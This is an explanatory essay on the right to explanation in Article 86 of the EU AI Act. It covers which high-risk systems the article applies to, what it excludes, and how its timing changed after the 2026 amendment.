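The European Union's AI Act includes a right to explanation that does not mention prediction. According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies when a deployer, the organisation using an AI system, bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

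All of this concerns a decision the deployer has already made. The refused loan applicant could ask what part her score played and what the main grounds for refusal were, but the article does not expressly entitle her to advice on what to change. BEUC holds that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge the decision effectively, which would require more detail, though still mostly about one case. The article's wording therefore gives some support to the view that prediction is the wrong test of an explanation, even if Günther and colleagues are right that explanations of single data points are unsuited to high-risk uses.

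Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes the list as exhaustive. The list covers certain uses in eight areas, such as employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. It includes scoring the creditworthiness of private people but not of companies.

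Article 86 does not cover self-driving cars. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), AI in vehicles can count as high-risk through a different route, as part of a product that other EU laws regulate. Annex III does include some systems for managing road traffic, but they come under its second point, critical infrastructure, which Article 86 expressly excludes. A passenger therefore cannot use the article to find out why a self-driving car braked.

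Whether this article covers an image classifier depends on what the classifier is used for. A system that identifies people by their faces may be on the list under biometrics or border control, while one that tells wolves from huskies is not. Medical devices, like vehicles, count as high-risk under product laws rather than through the list, so if a classifier misread a patient's scan, the patient would generally have no claim under this article.

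Translation isn't one of the eight areas, but a translation system could come under the article as part of a larger system. The European Commission proposes to treat several AI components as a single system if together they materially influence a decision about a person. It would exempt preparatory functions that are genuinely separable and don't materially influence how an official examines the case. This exemption could probably cover a program that translates document titles for filing, but probably not one that translates an asylum seeker's account of persecution for a second program to assess.

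Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general date of application for the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left the article and that date unchanged. But it postponed to 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. Until then, a lender could plausibly argue that it has no "high-risk" system to which the right applies.

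Some people may have to wait longer for a right to an explanation, because the amended Act's high-risk provisions cover a system already in use before the classification rules apply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private lender that leaves an old scoring system unchanged might never have to give its applicants an explanation under Article 86. Those applicants may still have a claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 may have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right.
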